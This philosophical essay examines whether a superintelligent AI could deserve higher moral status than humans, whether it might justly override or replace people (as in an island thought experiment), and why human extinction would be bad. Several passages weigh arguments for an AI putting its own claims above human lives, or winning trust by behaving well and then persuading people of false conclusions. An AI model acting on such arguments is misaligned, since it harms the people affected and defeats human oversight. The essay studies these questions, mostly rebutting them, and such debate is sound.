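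Erler finds this possible but unlikely. In the usual accounts of how AI might destroy humanity, a powerful and typically unconscious system pursues a goal that people gave it, in a way they never intended. In one example, a system asked to cure cancer gives it to everybody because that is the fastest way to find a cure. People design such systems as tools, not as beings with moral status, so there is little reason to expect them to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in an heir. Erler also notes that successors powerful enough to stop a hostile superintelligence could presumably have saved the humans too.

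The first point is good, but it is weaker now that companies train assistants with something like personalities as well as single-purpose tools. An assistant that went wrong might keep more human traits than the machine in Erler's example. The appeal to Cain is weak because his descendants could turn out well by being human, with the same capacities for love and remorse as Abel's would have had. Absorbing much of human life would not make a superintelligence our heir either, just as a burglar does not become his victim's heir by reading all her letters.

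In their answer, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça object to calling an AI "rogue", since the word suggests a conscious being that chooses to be dishonest. They agree that an AI without consciousness, blindly carrying out orders, would not preserve the value humans have, even if it were useful for preventing extinction. They hope for successors that could become conscious, perhaps hybrids of computers and lab-grown brain tissue. This makes their position more plausible, but it removes most of their reason for calling the superintelligence a super-successor, because being made and educated by humans would no longer be enough without consciousness.

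## Would a superior mind be entitled to use or override us?

A superintelligence might matter morally even if it isn't humanity's heir. If it is conscious, its life goes well, and it reasons better than any human about everything, including right and wrong, it might seem entitled to treat us as we treat cattle, and we might seem obliged to let it.

A superior mind could count for more than a human in two ways. First, it might have more at stake. The philosopher Tom Regan imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Regan thought that animals have the same basic rights as people, but he still chose to throw the dog overboard, because a dog loses less by dying. Second, its interests might count for more even when the stakes are equal. If a machine and a woman had equally bad headaches and there was only enough medicine for one, the machine would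 have the stronger claim because of what it is. Shulman and Bostrom call the first kind of being a "super-beneficiary" and the second, which has superhuman moral status, a "super-patient". They regard super-patients as the more controversial possibility.

### Is there any status above a person's?

Most people believe that all persons have the same moral status, however clever they are. The philosopher Allen Buchanan defends a version of this belief in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). On his view, a person is a being that can act for reasons, hold others to account and answer for what it does. Going far beyond this threshold doesn't raise a being's moral status, just as knowing a lot about politics doesn't give a voter extra votes. On this view, a superintelligence would be a very capable person with the same basic rights as any other person.

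On a scalar view, a being's moral status rises with its capacities. Kagan argues in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* that the features that make a being matter come in degrees, so we should expect beings with more of them to count for more unless something prevents it. He accepts that some beings could therefore have a higher status than ours, and finds this humbling but not unacceptable. He is more troubled that ordinary adults also differ in their capacities, which seems to imply that some of us count for slightly less than others.

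Kagan answers that moral rules have to suit the agents that follow them. People are bad at measuring minds, so the best rules for them would probably have only about half a dozen levels of moral status, with all ordinary adults at the same level. This protects humans from one another. But a superintelligence might be very good at measuring minds, so the best rules for it might have thousands of levels and might place a slow learner below a physicist.

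Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, takes a position between these two. He compares moral status to the classes at a Spanish school, where small differences in ability don't change a student's class but large ones do. All humans might belong in one class and a superintelligence in the next one up. His evidence is that we already recognise three levels of status: none for rocks, some for sheep and more for persons. He thinks we are unlikely to be at the highest level, since the capacity to reason seems to have no upper limit.

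This is weak evidence. The existence of lower levels of moral status doesn't imply that there is one above ours. We can also describe what separates the levels we know, since a rock feels nothing and a sheep can't answer for its actions. Agar replies that we shouldn't expect to be able to describe the next difference, because anyone who really understood the higher kind of reasoning would be capable of it. That would explain our ignorance if a higher status exists, but he admits that we would be just as ignorant if it didn't.

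McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suspects Buchanan is right that merely having more of our capacities would not be enough for higher moral status. But he thinks "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, might have capacities of a new kind, such as a form of free will that many philosophers doubt humans possess, or the ability to experience other people's feelings directly while also reflecting on them from their own point of view. He says these speculations prove nothing, but the idea of a single threshold with all of us above it strikes him as "too congenial to be true".

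McMahan also works out what a higher status might involve. Few people think that killing an innocent person is always wrong. Suppose it is permissible if nothing else will save 1,000 others from being murdered. He finds it plausible that killing a human would also be permissible to save 950 or 900 supra-persons, and that killing a supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 humans. On these invented figures, a supra-person counts for between about 1.05 and 2 humans. That would give supra-persons an advantage in a disaster, but it wouldn't permit them to farm us.

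Agar thinks a higher status would allow much more. He distinguishes supreme emergencies, in which sacrificing someone prevents a catastrophe, from "supreme opportunities", in which it brings a great benefit. We don't let doctors kill a person for research, however valuable, but we do let them kill monkeys. Agar considers two reasons persons might have this protection. One is that they can reason about what to do, which would still be true if higher beings existed. The other is that they have the highest status of anyone involved, which would stop being true. He prefers the second because we sacrifice things of lower status to benefit those of higher status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys to help people.

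But the first explanation fits these cases equally well, since neither carrots nor monkeys can reason as persons do. To favour the second, Agar would need a case in which somebody's higher rank made it permissible to use beings who *can* reason this way, and we have no such case. The second explanation also makes human rights oddly fragile, because a woman could lose her protection when somebody switched on a machine that would benefit from her death.

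### An island with a million people

Suppose a superintelligence wants to build on an island where a million people live. They refuse to leave, and building there would kill them. They have an average of 40 good years left each, so together they would lose 40 million good years. The superintelligence would gain as much well-being as 100 million good human years contain. No other site would do, but it would still live extremely well without the island.

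A total utilitarian would let the machine build, because it would gain 100 million years of well-being and the islanders would lose 40 million. She counts a unit of well-being equally whoever has it, so she needn't think the machine has a higher status. By the same reasoning, she would protect the islanders if the machine stood to gain only 10 million years, and she would have them dismantle it if they would gain more from the parts than it would lose.

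A scalar-status theorist might let the machine build even for the smaller gain. If its well-being counts five times as much as a human's, its 10 million years count as 50 million, which is enough to outweigh the islanders' interests. But higher status might mainly give the machine stronger rights, without giving all its interests more weight. The scalar view would then probably forbid the building. If McMahan's figures scale proportionally, killing a million people would be justified only to save about 900 million supra-persons from murder, and one machine's extra happiness falls far short of that.

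A Kantian would forbid killing the islanders, however large the gain. They can act for reasons, which gives each of them a dignity that nobody may trade for a benefit. Kant required us to treat persons as ends, and killing them because they are in the way fails to do that. This holds even if the machine wants only the land and so isn't using them as means, as it would be if it wanted their brains for experiments. Kant's principle covers all rational beings, so if the superintelligence is one, the islanders may not enslave it or kill it for its electricity.

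Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if it can't be justified to each person by principles that no one could reasonably reject. They compare complaints one person at a time, so a million people's small pleasures can't together outweigh one person's death. This usually protects the few against the many, but here a single being would get the entire benefit, and its gain is 2.5 million times as large as the average islander's loss. A contractualist who looked only at the size of gains and losses would have to side with the machine.

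She can avoid this by also considering how well off each party would be otherwise. If the machine doesn't build, it will still be better off than any human in history, whereas if it does, the islanders will be dead. They can therefore reasonably reject a principle that allows it to build. Her verdict is harder to predict if the machine would die without the island, because then it too would lose everything.

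Another tradition bases morality on the bargains that self-interested parties would strike. As Shulman and Bostrom observe, such theories might entitle humans to a large share of resources while humans are much more powerful than digital minds. Once a superintelligence was the stronger party, humans would be entitled to very little. Anyone who uses such a theory to justify keeping machines subordinate today is therefore accepting a rule that could later justify machines in dispossessing humans.

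### Can we object if we eat pigs?

If we may kill pigs because we are more intelligent than they are, it seems that a machine that exceeds us by an even greater margin may kill us. Someone who eats pork can reject this conclusion by denying that greater intelligence itself gives us the right. Pigs can't reason about what they owe one another or demand that others justify themselves, and we can. If we may use pigs only because they lack these abilities, the machine's greater intelligence gives it no similar right over us.

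This defence would give some humans no more protection than animals. McMahan points out that some people are born with such severe cognitive limitations that they will never reason better than some animals do. Most people think it permissible to kill a chimpanzee to transplant its organs into a human, but nobody would suggest killing one of these humans for the same purpose, even to save several lives. So most people don't really believe that the ability to reason is what protects us. Many probably think it is membership of our species, but a machine need not share that reason.

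This example also offers some comfort. We already refuse to use people whose minds are far weaker than ours, so a large gap in ability doesn't automatically make it permissible to use someone. A superintelligence could treat us the way we try to treat such people.

The bacon eater could instead admit that people treat pigs wrongly. Kagan believes that animals count for less than people, but he still calls our treatment of them "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". McMahan thinks that the extra pleasure people get from a meal with meat, compared with one without it, is trivial next to the suffering it requires. If they are right, even a being with a much higher moral status than ours would need a serious reason to harm us. Factory farms may show how powerful beings are likely to treat weaker ones, but they don't show that powerful beings are entitled to act that way.

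Defending our present practice by insisting that animals have a lower status is risky. The philosopher Dustin Crummett observes that if animals and people had the same status, principles that favour the worse off would require us to give animals' interests heavy priority, because animals have so little well-being compared with us. Someone who finds this absurd can avoid it by giving mice a lower status. But the same reasoning could give the islanders a lower status than a superintelligence, which would weaken one of the best points in their favour, that they are much worse off than it is.

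*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* considers a milder comparison. Adults exclude children from politics and run institutions that are too complicated for them, so beings capable of far better cooperation might be entitled to exclude us in the same way. This comparison might support taking away our votes, although children's exclusion ends when they grow up. It does not support taking the island, because authority over children does not include a right to exploit them, for example by selling a child's kidney.

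### Should we take its word for it?

A superintelligence could tell the islanders that it has considered all these theories and that, for reasons they can't follow, they ought to give way. Agar thinks that, in principle, we should defer to sincere beings who reason much better than we do when they make judgments about moral status. He finds it absurd that 0.999… (with the nines going on forever) equals 1, but believes it because better mathematicians do. He also cites the philosopher Michael Smith's theory that true moral claims are those we would accept if we were ideally rational and informed. A superintelligence would be closer to that ideal than we are.

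But people trust mathematicians partly because others can check their proofs, and we have no agreed way to check moral claims. Winning every argument would be weak evidence that the machine was right, because it might be able to persuade us of false conclusions as easily as true ones.

Better evidence would be a record of moral judgments that people first resisted but later accepted after thinking for themselves. Someone in 1700 who said that slavery was wrong, and gave the reasons that eventually convinced others, would have earned some trust. It would also help if the machine often reached conclusions that went against its own interests, or if other systems with nothing to gain agreed with it. People could also give it a disguised version of the island case, so that it didn't know which side it was on. None of these tests is conclusive, since a machine might behave well for years to win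 our trust.

A machine's demand for the islanders' deaths might be evidence that it is not wise. Suppose we are 90 percent sure that the machine is wise and sincere. Suppose also that a wise and sincere machine would make this demand in 1 percent of such cases, and any other machine in 50 percent. Once the machine makes the demand, the probability that it is wise and sincere falls to about 15 percent. If wise beings would often make such demands, as Agar's view suggests, the demand would be much weaker evidence. But to judge how often they would, we would already need to know how wise beings treat their inferiors, which is what we hoped to learn from the machine.

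Even if the islanders believed the machine, they might not have to consent. A healthy man may refuse to give up his organs even if he agrees that they would save five patients. To show that he must consent, a doctor would need to show that the patients have a right to his organs. Similarly, the machine would need to show that it has a right to the island, and if Agar is correct about higher status, it couldn't explain that right to the people who would die as a result.

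A wise agent might sometimes be justified in overriding people who refuse. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend an imaginary "God Machine" that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. They argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom and that preventing harm to victims justifies the restrictions. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) questions whether anything can count as a moral improvement if it takes away people's choice of whether to try to be good. Persson and Savulescu seem to have the better case when the machine blocks a murder, because the victim's life matters more than the murderer's chance to choose well. But on the island, the people who refuse are the potential victims, so a God Machine would have to stop the superintelligence.

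A wise machine would also have less reason than a stupid one to kill a million people for their land. It could offer them something they wanted more, redesign its building, or build on the Moon. The thought experiment stipulates that there is no other site, but it would be surprising if a real superintelligence couldn't find an alternative.

In practice the demand might come from the machine's owners. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* warns that even if nobody can make people more moral by biological means, a bogus science of doing so could help authoritarians rule unjustly. A government could similarly misuse the claim that its AI was morally wiser than its citizens, who would have good reason to ask who had trained the AI and who could switch it off.

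### A complaint against the makers

Agar assumes that beings above persons, whom he calls post-persons, would behave perfectly and never take more than their status entitled them to. He concludes that their human victims would have no complaint against the post-persons, but would have one against whoever created them. This should worry people who look forward to higher beings. Agar compares the case with climate change. If the seas rise and the survivors share the remaining food fairly, those who still go hungry should blame the people who let the shortage happen.

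Agar thinks post-persons would be especially needy morally, because their needs would come before ours. He argues that nobody is obliged to create such needs, and that people can avoid them by not creating post-persons. He also doubts that humans would receive enough in return. Doctors have used monkeys to study Parkinson's disease, but no doctor would treat a monkey for it while human patients were waiting. He allows that enough wealth for everyone might solve the problem. Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to reserve one ten-thousandth of all resources for humans depends on the same hope.

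Shiller and other supporters of replacement would say that we do have a duty to create better-off beings. They could accept the loss to humans for the sake of a better world. But they can't also reassure people that a morally perfect superintelligence would be safe to live with. Its moral perfection would not protect us if it had a much higher status than ours and higher status permitted it to use us. Without a higher status, its superior mind would not entitle it to take anyone's island.

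## What would be lost if humanity ended?

A superintelligence that killed a million islanders for their land would wrong the islanders. If it killed everybody, it would wrong eight billion people and also end the human species. Philosophers disagree about whether the end of the species would be bad apart from the deaths.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Going extinct differs from being extinct much as dying differs from being dead. Going extinct is what happens to people while the species ends, and being extinct is the absence of humans afterwards. Someone may fear a painful death without minding that they will one day not exist, or they may mind both.

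An equivalence view holds that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct. It is terrible if people suffer or die early, but the absence of humans afterwards doesn't make extinction worse, because nobody is left to be worse off. A further-loss view holds that being extinct is bad too, so even a painless and voluntary end could be a tragedy. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no humans, but almost all of them condemn killing people to bring this about.

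The first two views differ on Parfit's comparison of peace with two wars, one that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone. With today's population, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the larger one would kill another 80 million. On an equivalence view, the step from peace to the smaller war is therefore about a hundred times as bad as the step from there to extinction. Parfit thought the second step was much worse. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly, but other people will outlive them.

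The three positions give different verdicts on two ways in which artificial minds might replace us.

| Position | An AI kills everyone | Humans dwindle by choice while artificial minds flourish |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the deaths and suffering | Not bad, unless the last generations suffer |
| Further loss | Terrible, and worse still if the AI creates nothing of value | Bad if the artificial minds can't carry on what mattered about humanity |
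| Pro-extinctionism | A terrible way to reach a better situation | The end of humans is good, but the new minds may be bad if they suffer |

The second case is the gentle ending that Shiller recommends. Further-loss views don't settle this case until their supporters say what the loss is. Some writers define humanity so broadly that it would not have ended. Ord, for example, would include any new moral agents that humans create. But if something valuable disappears with the last human, it is still lost even if we call the machines "humanity".

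### Happiness, art and unfinished work

A total utilitarian thinks extinction would be bad because it would deprive the world of future happiness. On this view, happy machines could make up for the loss. The philosopher Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, objects that most people care about extinction for other reasons. A large enough dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, but losing the dystopia would hardly seem as bad.

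Other people care more about science, art and moral progress. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. The species survives, but nobody will ever again write a song or discover anything. Someone who values humanity only for its achievements should think this is no better than extinction. Finneron-Burns observes that such a person also shouldn't mind if machines replaced humans and went on achieving things. He might even want to get the machines ready before a disaster wipes us out.

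This seems right for some achievements and wrong for others. A patient doesn't care who discovers her medicine, but a marathon runner with a torn muscle gets no comfort from seeing a car cross the finishing line. If humans hope to understand the universe, a machine might do it in their place, though some people would feel like the runner. But no machine can fulfil the hope that humans will one day live together in peace if there are no humans left.

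### The people who come after us

Extinction could also damage lives that are already under way. Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) presents the thought experiment that Danaher later adapted, in which you live a normal lifespan but an asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after your death. (By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after we die.) Scheffler thinks few of us would be indifferent, even though we wouldn't be there to see it. The asteroid would end torture as well as love, but he thinks few of us would add up the good and bad consequences before deciding whether to be upset.

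Scheffler expects that many activities would seem less worthwhile. A cancer researcher keeps working even though she knows that a cure may arrive only after her death. The asteroid would discourage her, because even a cure discovered tomorrow would help patients for only a short time. He expects the same of projects that need a future audience, keep up a tradition or serve a nation that people want to outlast them.

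The asteroid also kills everyone you love, which might explain the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but most of the characters lose interest in nearly everything, including sex. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, an assumption he calls the afterlife conjecture.

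He concludes from it that, in some ways, the arrival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis, but universal infertility would be a catastrophe.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, replies that the novel can't show this, because in it the present generation dies and nobody follows. People find the combination catastrophic. A fairer test would offer them very long lives but no successors, which is roughly what a successful superintelligence might make possible. The cancer researcher could then finish her own research. If many people would accept that offer, they may need a long future for their projects, whoever is in it. Hiller recommends asking people, which is sensible because Scheffler relies on a novel and on what he admits are conjectures.

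Some human projects could keep their point if machines succeeded us, but others could not. Machines would have no use for a cure for cancer. A composer might be content with artificial listeners, provided they really heard the music, and a Welsh poet might be glad of machines that went on writing in Welsh. Scheffler thinks that surviving friends and communities make the future seem more "like a party one had to leave early" and less like a room full of strangers. Machines that had lived among people for generations might count as such friends, but a superintelligence that took no interest in human projects would be a stranger.

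The successors would also have to actually have the qualities they appeared to have. As Danaher notes, Scheffler doubts that a pill could restore the value of our lives by making us falsely believe that future generations were coming. If the last humans died content because the machines appeared to love music, but the machines felt nothing, those people would have lost what they cared about without knowing it.

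### Humanity as something to sustain

Scheffler's argument depends on what the people alive before the end care about. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers a reason to sustain humanity that doesn't depend on this. Humanity might have final value, which means it is valuable for its own sake, apart from its usefulness to anyone. The appropriate response to such value is to sustain humanity.

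Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, doesn't think we should have children merely because they would be happy. He compares having children with making promises. We ought to keep the promises we make, but we have no duty to make more promises just so that we can keep them. Frick therefore needs another explanation of why extinction matters, and one is that humanity is valuable for its own sake.

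Finneron-Burns quotes Frick's remark that someone can cherish and protect a valuable thing without wanting more of it. A person can admire the Great Sphinx, for example, without wanting a second one. Finneron-Burns objects that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die, so humanity would soon be gone if we cherished the people alive now but had no children. Her own comparison with a forest suggests an answer. A forester plants saplings to keep the forest going, without having to believe that every extra tree improves the world. Frick can likewise say that we should have enough children to keep humanity going, without saying that we should have as many as possible.

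It is less clear whether machines could keep humanity going. Frick thinks humanity is special for its complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and sense of history. Machines might one day have all of these. He also imagines successive generations of humans who don't know that earlier ones existed. The species would survive, he says, but much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. Machines that remembered Bach and the abolition of slavery, and saw themselves as carrying on from there, might preserve more of it than those humans would.

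But if humanity is valuable as the forest is, its replacement is still a loss. When a beech wood dies and somebody plants spruces, the hill has a forest, but not the old one. Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion by defining humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to die out. That goes too far, because leaving kind and happy machines behind would still be better than leaving nothing. She also has to explain why the human bodies matter, and her reason is that we care whether it is our own kind that reasons, has a culture and flourishes.

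Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, but he doesn't suggest that it must run everything. A few million flourishing humans might be enough, even if machines had the rest of the planet.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing Conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a more direct reason to object to replacement. He distinguishes between caring about value and caring about the particular things that have it. Someone who cares only about value should be pleased whenever something better replaces something good. He thinks it is also normal and reasonable to want to keep a valuable thing because it is that thing, and that we have reason to regret its destruction even if its replacement is better.

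Suppose a town could demolish its medieval church and use the stone to build a finer one. Many people would refuse, and not necessarily because they think the old church is finer. Cohen also describes attachments that have little to do with quality. He had kept a worn eraser for decades, and would have hated to lose it even if he could have replaced it with an identical one.

Cohen's examples are mostly much smaller than a species, but Mogensen groups him with Frick among philosophers who emphasise conserving valuable things that already exist. Applied to humanity, Cohen's attitude gives us a reason to want humans to continue even if Shiller is right that artificial minds would be happier, wiser and kinder. This reason isn't biased against machines, because it would also count against deleting conscious machines, once they existed, to make room for better models.

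Cohen defends a bias in favour of existing things but doesn't claim that it should always prevail. A town should probably demolish its church if that is the only way to build a hospital. It is hard to say how strong the bias should be. If existing things counted double, for example, the bias would favour keeping humanity over successors one and a half times as good as us, but not over successors a hundred times as good. Cohen would probably dislike multiplying value in this way, but anyone who relies on his argument needs some idea of when other considerations outweigh the bias.

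His argument also counts more against replacement than against change. A college can survive the death of everyone who belonged to it in 1950. Likewise, if humans gradually altered themselves over a thousand years while keeping their memories, languages and friendships, humanity might become something else without being replaced. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, mentions the view that extinction would be bad because it would put an end to valuable cultural artefacts. Machines could preserve these, and a careful one would do so better than most people, though a Stradivarius loses much of its point if nobody plays it.

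### Does it matter when the end comes?

Humans will die out eventually, whatever anyone does about AI. *On becoming extinct* (Lenman, 2002) argues that, from an impersonal standpoint, it doesn't matter exactly when. People can reasonably want successors, but Lenman thinks their reasons are personal and local rather than based on a grand story about the species.

A comparison between space and time supports him. Few people think a world of eight billion humans is badly incomplete because it doesn't have eighty billion, so it is not obvious why eight billion people in each of the next thousand centuries should be so much better than eight billion in each of the next ten. Delaying extinction also doesn't remove the despair that Scheffler describes. If the last generation will be miserable, delay only changes which generation that is.

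A woman who dies at 30 instead of 90 loses sixty years, but if humanity ends early, the people who would have come later never exist to lose anything. So the fact that it matters when a person dies, even though everybody does, doesn't by itself show that it matters when humanity ends. Lenman's position is harder to accept if humanity has something worthwhile to finish, because an early end could then leave it incomplete, in the way that a symphony that stops in the middle of the second movement is incomplete and a short symphony isn't.

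The philosopher Cholbi disputes the idea that only people within particular generations have reason to think extinction bad. He argues that people who cared only about experiences, or only about consequences, or who took an impersonal view of the future, would have at least as much reason to hope that humanity outlives them. Handfield's view is closer to Lenman's. He thinks the main reasons to keep the species going will come from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending it at some point, so our descendants may face a tragic choice between the two kinds of reason.

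Even if Lenman is right, his argument does little to justify a company's rush to build superintelligence. If a superintelligence kills everyone in 2035, the last generation will be us and our children, and Lenman accepts that we have local and personal reasons to want to prevent that.

### Complaints from people who don't exist

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, asks which of four objections to extinction an individual could raise under contractualism: that it would prevent millions of births, destroy rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, or traumatise them. She accepts only the last two. She rejects the first because people who are never born have no interests for us to ignore, and the second because civilisation is not a person and so has no complaint to make.

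If an AI kills everyone, eight billion people therefore have an overwhelming complaint, but nobody has a complaint if humans freely stop having children and no one suffers against their will. The people in James's novel are in despair and never chose to be infertile, so they would have a complaint if somebody had caused their infertility.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that contractualists could also give weight to people who might have existed. They draw on a late paper in which Parfit argued that existing can be good for a person without being *better* for her than not existing. If we don't create her, we have failed to benefit her, and they think this could give her a claim on us, though not necessarily one equal to the claims of existing people. They reject the stronger view that never existing is worse for someone than a happy life. Almost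 everything we do affects who will be born, so that view would imply that we constantly harm countless people who never come to exist.

If possible people have a claim to exist, a peaceful extinction would be wrong in at least one way. But a possible machine with a thousand happy years ahead of it would also have a claim to exist. Its claim might be stronger than a possible human child's, in which case the same argument would support replacing humanity with such machines.

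### The argument from suffering

Pro-extinctionists think the loss is smaller than the relief. The philosopher David Benatar argues as follows.

1. For someone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good.
2. The absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy its absence.
3. The absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody exists who is deprived of it.
4. So never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, and it would be better if no more people were born.

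Benatar's second and third premises are hard to reconcile. If the absence of pleasure is bad only when somebody is deprived of it, the absence of pain should be good only when somebody is spared it. Benatar can answer that his asymmetry explains why we shouldn't create miserable people but needn't create happy ones. But Frick offers an explanation of this that doesn't imply that nobody should have children. Benatar's argument also implies that a life of eighty wonderful years and a single toothache is worse than never having lived.

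Other pessimists argue from the suffering in the world today. More than 700 million people don't get enough to eat, and hundreds of millions suffer from depression or anxiety. This suffering matters, and even Frick doesn't want humanity to continue in misery. If every future human life were going to be wretched, extinction might well be better. But many lives go well, and hunger is a stronger reason to feed people than to let humanity end.

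Benatar wants humans to die out by having no more children, and he rejects killing. He suggests that creating a few more people might be justified if it made the last generations' lives less miserable. Successionists can't easily use his argument, because it applies to anything that can suffer. Someone who accepts it should also oppose creating artificial minds, unless their lives would contain no pain. The environmental case for human extinction would support replacing humans with machines only if the machines took up less of the Earth than we do.

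### Which replacements do these reasons rule out?

Every reason here that concerns living people counts against an AI that kills them and takes their place. Under the equivalence view and Finneron-Burns's contractualism, only what happens to such people can make replacement wrong, so any replacement that is voluntary and causes no suffering is acceptable, even if the successors feel nothing. Concern for happiness, art or moral agency is a reason to oppose successors only if they lack these things. Under Scheffler's argument, the successors must also care about enough of what we care about.

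Cohen's conservatism counts against replacing humanity, however gently. So does Frick's view, if humanity itself has value and not just its abilities. Loyalty to one's own kind would be another reason against it. None of these reasons justifies forcing people to have children. They also don't rule out creating better minds than ours, as long as enough humans go on living well beside them.

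## Is preferring humanity a prejudice?

If loyalty to our own kind is respectable, it is a reason to oppose even a gentle replacement of humanity. Larry Page thought it wasn't respectable and accused Elon Musk of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight just because of its species. The word dates from the 1970s, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). According to *Science and Speciesism*, only a minority of ethicists defend any version of speciesism, though that minority includes some very good philosophers.

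### What Singer's charge covers

Singer was writing about animals. Applied to machines, his argument goes like this:

1. Similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
2. A conscious machine could have interests similar to a human's, such as an interest in not being in pain.
3. So anyone who gives the machine's pain less weight merely because the machine isn't human makes the same kind of mistake as a racist, who gives less weight to the pain of people of another race.

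In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer says that the bias against animals parallels racism and sexism "in important respects". Much of the appeal of his first premise comes from the weakness of the alternatives. If people's claim to equal treatment depended on equal intelligence, new test results could threaten it. In a passage quoted in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, Singer therefore calls equality a moral ideal about how we should treat people, not a claim about their abilities. Treating people equally in this sense means giving a slow learner's toothache the same weight as a professor's.

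Singer's argument also supports humans' claims against those of cleverer machines. If ability makes no difference to how much a pain matters, ours would matter as much as a similar pain in a superintelligence. Successionists who use this argument against people who favour humans can't also argue that machines deserve the future because they are more intelligent. Successionists can still argue that machines would have more interests than we do, or stronger ones, but they then have to defend adding up well-being across individuals.

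Suppose that during a power cut a technician can spare either one man or two conscious machines an hour of pain that would be equally bad for each of them. Under Singer's principle, the technician should spare the machines, and choosing the man merely because he is human is what Singer objects to. But a man who doesn't want a machine to kill him would object just as much if the killer were human, so he isn't giving his interests more weight than anybody else's because of species.

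Changing the killer is a good way to test other people's objections too. A dictator might plan to kill everyone and raise a generation of healthier, happier, genetically improved children in their place. Those children would be human, so anyone who would oppose him as fiercely as she would oppose a murderous superintelligence isn't relying on a preference for her species. Most people would surely oppose him that fiercely.

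Singer's own views support them. He thinks it is especially serious to kill a person, meaning a being aware of itself as existing over time, and nearly all the human victims of a superintelligence would be persons in this sense. A machine that killed them because it gave their interests no weight would have the bias Singer condemns, so Page's accusation would fit that machine better than it fits Musk.

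The charge of prejudice does apply to someone who doesn't care whether machines suffer. It may also apply to someone who opposes a painless, voluntary replacement of humanity only because the successors wouldn't be human. That person needs to justify preferring humans simply because they are human.

### Important to us

The best-known defence of preferring humanity is *The Human Prejudice* (2006), by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. He agrees that humans have no special importance to the universe, but thinks nothing else does either, because there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could matter. Humans are more important *to us*, and people who favour them need not claim more than that. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking how rational they are.

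A racist could say that white people are more important to *him*. Williams replies that racists have rarely treated race as a sufficient reason. When challenged, they claimed that their victims were intellectually or morally weak, and these claims were false and helped oppress them. "She's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such support.

That is a real difference, but Williams admits that it doesn't prove the preference innocent. A racist who dropped the false claims and said only that he preferred white people would be more honest, but not much better. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, one of Williams's critics, makes a similar point. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they might work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer the objection about a racist who makes no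 false claims.

Williams then asks critics such as Singer why a being's self-awareness and rationality should matter when its species should not. If those traits matter because we value them, Williams says, we also value humanity. If they matter because the universe is better for containing them, the critics have gone back to the cosmic point of view.

*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, an outline of his essay, includes a third option for the critic, the objection that people can reject human privilege from a human point of view. An English abolitionist in 1790 could see from his own point of view that an African's pain was as bad as an Englishman's. In the same way, a human who hates pain may conclude that she should hate it in machines. Williams shows that preferring humans needn't rest on a mistake about our place in the universe, but our own values, applied consistently,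 may still extend beyond our species.

Williams also attacks the impartial observer, an imaginary figure utilitarians often invoke, who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thinks anybody who really did this, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take in happiness as well. Grau answers that an observer at all like us would be in such torment that the happiness would be little consolation. Grau may be right, but we can weigh the world's pain fairly without feeling all of it. A health minister, for example, can see that malaria kills more people than snakebite does without grieving for each victim.

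### Benevolent managers

At the end of his essay, Williams imagines that intelligent aliens arrive. If they want to eat us, he thinks that it would be crazy to debate whether they have the right and that we should defend ourselves.

His harder case involves aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and quite good-looking. They have much more experience running peaceful societies than we do, and they have found that too much loyalty to one's own species makes a society unstable. So they painlessly rid us of our prejudices and of some of our culture. Some humans collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity".

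Williams then makes the case harder by supposing that the aliens, who know our history well, might conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. A human who has given up every preference for her own species might want to disagree, but she couldn't be sure her reluctance wasn't one more selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

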